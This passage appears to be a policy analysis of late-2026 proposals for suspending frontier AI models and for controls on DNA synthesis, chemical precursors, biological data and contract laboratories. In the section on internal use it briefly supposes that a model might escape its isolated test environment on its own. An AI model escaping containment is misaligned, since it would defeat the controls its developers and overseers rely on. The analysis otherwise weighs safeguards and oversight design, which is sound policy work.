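Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would limit such improvisation. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft leaves suspension to the court and expressly forbids every department other than Commerce from suspending a model's development or use.

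Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He seems right, since officials did not need a judge's permission in June. Giving up improvised powers makes sense only if their replacement works at least as quickly in an emergency.

The FRONTIER Act's version leaves some room for evasion, because an official could claim to be worried about foreign access rather than an imminent catastrophe. But the clause applies whenever catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for acting, so a court could look beyond the official's stated reason.

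### Delay and weak testing capacity

Companies object that compulsory reviews will delay useful products, including tools for medical research and defence against hackers. If developers submit 20 models or major updates a year and each waits 30 days, the total delay is 600 days. If a screening test clears 16 of them in a day each and only four need the full 30 days, the total falls to 136 days. OpenAI's blueprint similarly calls for clear thresholds for when a new version of a tested model needs another evaluation.

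The government may also lack the staff to do the work, and OpenAI wants it to build up CAISI before making the centre's evaluations compulsory. That sequence is sensible, but without a fixed date the evaluations might never become compulsory. Under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would start after 18 months, while the power to issue emergency orders would start almost immediately. This staggered start is a good approach because an agency needs far fewer people to act on a few alarming reports than to test every new model.

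Outside testers can fill part of the gap, but Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-wrote the American AI Security Act, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a reason to use outside testing alongside government reviews.

OpenAI's blueprint and the American AI Security Act both let a company release its model if the government misses its deadline. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also lets a government make the law ineffective by underfunding the testers.

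Suppose the NSA can review three models a month and four arrive. After six months, the queue holds six models, or two months of work, so a newly submitted model reaches the 60-day limit before anyone has looked at it. If the law instead blocked every model until its review was complete, the same staff shortage would delay new releases by longer each month.

If the deadline passes without a decision, a developer should be free to sell a model that showed no warning signs in the screening test. A model that did show warning signs should stay off the market until the agency decides. To prevent endless delay, the agency should have to ask a court for more time after, say, 90 days.

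### Political misuse and capture

A president could block a release to punish a company that criticises him, or refuse to block one by a friendly company. The FRONTIER Act's expiry dates, hearings and written findings are useful safeguards, but they have several gaps.

The Secretary must consult the technical official in charge of AI security before a suspension but can overrule that official. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the department has published methods that apply to the case, so a Secretary who publishes no methods never needs one.

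The limit on court review is more serious. A court can review a provisional order only after there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary suspends a model for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, the company may never get an ordinary ruling on whether the suspension was lawful. If the model earns $50 million a day, the suspension would cost the company $2.25 billion. The Secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but one well-timed suspension might be enough to help a rival.

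Congress could let the agency suspend a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within ten days. The judge would only have to check that the evidence was credible and the order no broader than necessary, not resolve the scientific questions. This would keep the speed of the FRONTIER Act and add much of the protection in Anthropic's draft. When the Secretary overrules the technical official, both opinions should go to Congress.

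Those changes would not help if the Secretary ignored a real danger. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the evaluators' referrals, so at least somebody outside the administration would know about the danger, but they could not suspend the model themselves. The law should require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days.

Companies can also capture a regulator by gaining so much influence over it that it serves their interests. In a paper cited in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns of capture and of "regulatory moats" around established companies. The worry is reasonable, since OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic has written its own bill.

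Licensing is the option most exposed to regulatory capture. An established company can keep selling its old models while it waits for approval of a new one, but a startup may have nothing else to sell. If a startup has enough cash to last a year, a 60-day review uses up about a sixth of that cash. Emergency orders burden newcomers less, because most models would never receive one. Limiting compulsory reviews to the most capable models and publishing how long each company waits would make favouritism easier to see.

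Bogen argues that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools. Her point supports some form of power to block releases, because otherwise a company could release the same model whether the review was honest or skewed in the company's favor.

### Dangerous models inside the company

A law limited to public releases would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal test and mainly involved an unreleased model. Employees may also use a new model before its safeguards are finished, and somebody may steal the weights.

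The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill prompted by that break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill might not have covered the break-in itself. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured tests.

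Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act can cover internal use and even development. The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally. In September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups urged the Senate to require more examination before both internal and external deployment.

Because a model can't be tested without running it, the law could let a small, vetted team run a new model on isolated computers and require an assessment before other staff get access. This would remove most of the danger of biological misuse from inside the company, since few people could use the model and the company would know who they were. It would be less reliable against a model that might escape the test environment on its own.

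### When is a risk imminent?

A biological attack can take months to prepare. By the time one is about to happen, the attacker may already have all the help he needs from the model, and suspending the model would achieve nothing. If a court read "imminent" in Anthropic's draft to mean "about to happen", the power to suspend a model would be almost useless against biological weapons.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk is better than the word "imminent" suggests. It covers "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition requires the risk to exist now but doesn't require an attack to be near. A model on sale that gives criminals serious help with a pathogen could qualify even if nobody has started planning an attack.

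But a judge might prefer the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and an evaluator worried about making a mistake might wait for stronger evidence than the law requires. Congress could prevent this by stating that the government does not have to identify an attacker or a planned attack.

However, developers already admit that they cannot rule out dangerous biological abilities in some models, so a very low standard would let a Secretary suspend almost any frontier model on that ground alone. An emergency order against a hosted model should therefore require evidence that its safeguards fail, as well as evidence of what the model can do without them.

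The decision to block a release must come earlier for open-weight models, because an order issued after the weights are published is too late. A serious and substantiated concern, the standard the EU uses for requiring safeguards, should be enough to delay publication of a frontier model's weights while evaluators finish their tests.

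## Controls on materials, laboratories and biological data

Anyone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon needs physical materials, so controls on those materials still work when an attacker uses an open-weight, stolen or foreign AI model. They can also offset some of the help a model gives. If a model triples an attacker's chance of success at the production stage, a control that cuts the chance of acquiring the materials by two-thirds leaves the overall chance unchanged.

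### How gene synthesis screening works

Biologists can order custom DNA or RNA online. The customer sends a sequence as text, and a company makes the molecule and ships it. Gene synthesis screening means that the company checks the order and the customer first.

Screening begins by comparing the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Regulators call a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to one of these a sequence of concern. Under the 2024 US framework, sellers were to check each window of 200 nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). The policy that replaced it in November 2026 applies to orders of 50 nucleotides or more. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a match does not prove danger, and the 2024 framework let sellers exempt matching sequences that pose no known risk.

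If the match is a real concern, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack explains this process on behalf of the companies that sell DNA in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A vaccine laboratory can often give a good reason for its order. If the customer can't, the company can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

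The company also keeps records for at least eight years under the new policy, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. After an attack, investigators could use them to find out who bought the DNA. But customers also pass DNA to one another without the seller seeing it. Federal guidance, described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that laboratories verify each recipient of a sequence of concern and record the transfer.

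### Benchtop machines and split orders

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, where no seller sees the sequence. Under the new US policy, a machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that this applies only to new machines (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy encourages manufacturers to replace old ones or buy them back, but doesn't require it. Writing for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

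A buyer might also divide an order among several sellers so that none of them sees the whole. A Senate bill would have sellers send information about possible sequences of concern to a shared system that looks for orders split this way. Drug developers will not want rivals to see their sequences, so the system would have to compare orders without revealing them.

### What tests of screening have found

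In the best-known test of order screening, which the FBI approved, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 sellers, and 36 shipped them. The sellers broke no law, and the pieces could not infect anyone by themselves, but many of the sellers said they screened their orders. The test took place before the current federal policy, so it measures the voluntary system.

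Another weakness is that most screening looks for resemblance to known threats, while AI design tools can propose proteins that look unfamiliar but might work the same way. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and several makers of screening software reported that existing programs had missed some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. After an update, the programs caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

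Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of DNA sellers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% of sellers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who picks a seller at random has a 28% chance of getting the DNA. If he tries five sellers, there is about an 81% chance that at least one fills the order, but a 99.8% chance that at least one catches it. Screening is therefore much stronger when sellers report dangerous orders to the police instead of just refusing them.

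The calculation assumes that he doesn't know which sellers screen. Monrad and colleagues want to preserve that uncertainty, but the new federal policy includes a public list of certified suppliers, which honest researchers need in order to comply. The list also gives some indication of which sellers are not certified. The only complete solution is to require every seller to screen.

Sentinel Bio's staff also admit that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, because laboratory methods and AI agents are improving. They are funding better screening software, but say they would make screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

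### From voluntary practice to federal policy

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s. Leading sellers of synthetic DNA then formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common protocol. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

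The 2024 framework put pressure on sellers indirectly, by telling federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened. It relied mostly on the companies' own word that they did. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement. Meanwhile, the old framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026, when sellers would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a list. Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, 11 days before the deadline, that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. The White House replaced the whole framework on 5 November, 15 months late.

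The new policy, known as NSTM-6, takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and the benchtop machines that make it from certified suppliers. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the services that screen orders and test them with realistic attacks. Those services will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.

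A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution. Universities will probably respond by controlling DNA purchases centrally, which should improve compliance but may delay ordinary experiments. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects biosafety officers to have much more work. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will have enough money for the work it must do in a short time.

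The policy doesn't cover companies and individuals without federal funding, who might include the people it is most important to stop. A future president could also revise the policy without approval from Congress.

### The bills in Congress and why sellers want one

Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* on 29 January 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would require everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to customers in the United States to screen orders and customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would review them at least every two years. It could provisionally add a newly discovered threat to the screening list while experts examined it. Auditors would test sellers at random intervals. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and clearly harmless products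 would be exempt from customer checks.

The maximum damages are $750,000 for a company and $500,000 for an individual. A large seller could easily afford that, but a court could also order it to comply, and it could lose every customer who receives federal funds. The bill's definition of a covered provider excludes a company that makes DNA in the United States and sells it only abroad. NTI wants Congress to cover sales to foreign customers.

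On 3 June 2026, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter asking Congress to require both screening and detailed records of what companies sell and to whom (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Mint reports that the signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, as well as the DNA sellers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. The Senate bill as introduced does not explicitly require companies to keep such records, but this requirement would be easy to add.

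Sellers want a mandate because screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. As Gammack points out, a seller that skips screening may win the order. One careless company can also undo the others' work, and a disaster involving synthetic DNA would presumably damage the whole industry.

They also have self-interested reasons to support the mandate. Many leading American firms already follow the standards in the bill, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), so a mandate would raise their rivals' costs more than their own. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks. The mandate would cost the AI companies that backed the letter even less, since other businesses would do the screening. This doesn't make the mandate a bad idea, but it is a reason to keep compliance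 affordable for small sellers. Free screening software already exists, and the bill would offer sellers technical help with ambiguous orders.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium's protocol | Members | None in law | In use |
| US policy NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Loss of funding; liability for false claims | Issued; full effect in October 2027 |
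| Senate bill S. 3741 | All sellers to customers in the United States | Up to $750,000 in damages; court orders | In committee |
| UK guidance of October 2024 | Nobody; sellers may follow it | None | Published |
| EU Biotech Act | Sellers in the EU market | National penalties | European Commission proposal of December 2025 |

A House bill, H.R. 10197, reached the Energy and Commerce Committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants sponsors to combine it with the Senate bill early in the new Congress.

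The European proposal would make screening compulsory, while Britain began with voluntary guidance. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign sellers want American customers. Those rules would give little protection against a seller with no American customers, so other countries need rules of their own.

### Controls on chemicals

Gene synthesis screening does nothing to prevent chemical weapons. The main international control on them is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member countries. It bans the production or possession of any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on the treaty's lists.

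The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, which determine the rules for inspections and trade. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and close precursors with hardly any peaceful use, Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Member countries must declare plants that handle more than set amounts, and international inspectors visit many of them. Members may not sell Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals to non-members, and must get a certificate of intended use before selling them Schedule 3 chemicals.

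The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban would immediately cover a new chemical weapon designed with AI, but inspectors and customs officers work mostly from the treaty's schedules of listed chemicals, which change slowly. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The treaty's members added such agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, but the change took effect only in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. A provisional listing procedure like the one in the Senate's DNA bill would also help here.

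The inspections are designed to find state programmes and misuse of industrial plants. Finding a small group depends more on national law and on the people who sell chemicals. Aum Shinrikyo bought supplies through companies it controlled, so sellers need to check that an order makes sense for the customer's business, as well as that the business is registered. EU law requires sellers of explosives precursors to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Governments could place the same duty on sellers of chemical weapons precursors and on firms that make unusual chemicals to order. Industry uses many precursors in such huge quantities that reporting every sale would be useless, so the duty should concentrate on new customers and on orders that don't fit the customer's business.

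Attackers can also steal chemicals. From 2007 the US Department of Homeland Security ran the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which covered about 3,200 high-risk sites by 2023. A site with more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical had to report it. The department then ranked the site's risk, approved its security plan, inspected it and checked workers' names against the federal terrorist watch list.

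The House voted 409 to 1 in July 2023 to extend the programme, but the Senate did not act and the authority lapsed on 28 July. Congress does not appear to have restored it by December 2026. Plants can still ask the department for advice, and other federal rules cover accidents and port security. But the department can no longer use this programme to check a new employee against the watch list or make a plant fix a weak fence.

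Restoring it should be one of the easiest decisions in this field. The rules had worked for 16 years and had almost unanimous support in the House, and they also protect against attackers who don't use AI.

### Biological data and design tools

Most biological data is harmless, and many scientists need it. A small share raises concern, such as data that links changes in a virus to how well it spreads. Someone with the right data can cheaply restore what a developer left out of an open-weight biology model.

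One proposal is to make access to biological data depend on risk. Ordinary data would stay public and sensitive data would go to registered researchers. Scientists could analyse the most dangerous data only inside a secure computer system, without downloading it. This would work better for new data than for data already released, because nobody can recall files that thousands of people have copied.

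Restricting access to biological data would also make some research slower and harder to check. Other scientists could not freely reproduce a result, and a small laboratory in a poor country might wait months for approval. Delays would do the most harm in an epidemic, when researchers everywhere need the virus's genome within days. The rules should exempt viruses that are already spreading, because withholding their genomes would slow vaccine development and do little to stop an attacker, who could get the virus from a patient.

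Congress is considering several bills on biological data, but most concern other problems. Two bills from September 2026 would have the federal cybersecurity agency treat genetic databases and biological manufacturing as critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026). That would help prevent theft but would not settle what researchers may publish. OpenAI has endorsed three others, including the Web of Biological Data Act, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*. That act follows a congressional commission's proposal to give scientists a single point of access to high-quality data. Such a system could include access controls, but without them it could make dangerous data easier to find.

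Biological design tools propose new proteins or other molecules. University teams often build them with too little compute to fall under rules based on training compute, and publish the weights. A better rule would apply to tools trained on the most sensitive data, or to those that show dangerous abilities in a test. Their developers could then host the tools for vetted users instead of publishing them. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers, for example, trained the model on genomes but excluded those of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

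A tool could also check its own designs against the list that DNA sellers use, but a user could remove that check from an open tool. The sellers' check is more reliable because a design can do no harm until someone makes it.

### Laboratories for hire

Contract research organisations do experiments for customers, and some automated laboratories run them with robots. Many small biotechnology companies depend on both. But a customer who hires a laboratory doesn't need the practical skill that most novices lacked in the 2025 laboratory trial, and an AI model can write the instructions.

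Sentinel Bio has started a programme on these services and on the supply of plasmids (small rings of DNA) and live pathogens. Contract laboratories could, much like DNA sellers, verify the customer, ask about the purpose of unusual work, keep records and report serious concerns. Their scientists, unlike DNA sellers, see the experiment and can notice when it doesn't match the stated aim. A customer might still divide a project among several laboratories, so laboratories too need a confidential way to compare warnings.

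American law already requires anyone who holds certain listed pathogens to register with the government, and the FBI checks people with access to them. Much of the remaining oversight applies only to federally funded work, so a privately funded laboratory working with unlisted organisms may face few rules. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) argue in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the country lacks clear and accountable oversight of biological risks. The Act, a Senate bill, would give the White House 90 days to assess the existing rules and plan improvements.

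Anthropic recommends enforceable standards for privately funded research and stronger local review committees. Applying the full rules to every laboratory would be wasteful, since most laboratories work with harmless cells and bacteria. A short declaration could be enough for those laboratories. Inspections could be reserved for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms or accept outside customers for such work.

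### Detection, protection and treatment

If prevention fails, the damage from a biological attack depends on how quickly people notice it and how well they can slow it down. A test for one known virus will miss a new one. Anthropic therefore recommends "pathogen-agnostic" monitoring, which looks for any unusual organism, for example by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues use the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring systems. They also devote a chapter to attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, because the prospect of being identified may deter attackers.

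Protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Anthropic proposes stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers and making it harder for diseases to spread through indoor air. Together, such measures can shrink an epidemic even when each is too weak alone. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others. If respirators cut transmission by 40%, the number falls to 1.5 and the epidemic still grows. If cleaner air then cuts the remaining transmission by 40%, the number falls to 0.9 and the epidemic shrinks.

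Medicines usually take longer. Governments can save time by paying for antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses, and by keeping factories and clinical trial plans ready. AI can speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but only if the scientists who make them can use it.

Chemical attacks leave much less time to respond. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, so a treatment that arrives the next day is too late for the worst cases. The United States keeps antidotes in containers around the country, within an hour of more than 90% of the population. Hospitals and ambulance crews also need training in decontamination. A chemical attack doesn't cause a long epidemic during which a better response could save most of the potential victims, so defence against chemical weapons depends more on prevention.

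### Can resilience replace rules for models?

The best argument for replacing rules on models with resilience is that dangerous abilities will eventually reach open-weight models, so rules for hosted models only delay access to them. Gronvall says screening is only one of many necessary measures, since people can alter organisms without making DNA from scratch. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

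But most of these defences are not ready, so the extra time that rules on models provide is valuable. The new DNA policy will not take full effect until October 2027 and covers only part of the market. Old benchtop machines remain in use, and the security programme for chemical plants has lapsed. Removing safeguards from models now would mean relying on these incomplete defences.

If every DNA seller screened orders reliably and health authorities could contain a new virus within weeks, developers could safely answer more biology questions, and they should begin with vetted scientists. The case for relaxing the rules on chemical weapons would depend on controls over precursor chemicals and chemical plants, rather than on better vaccines.
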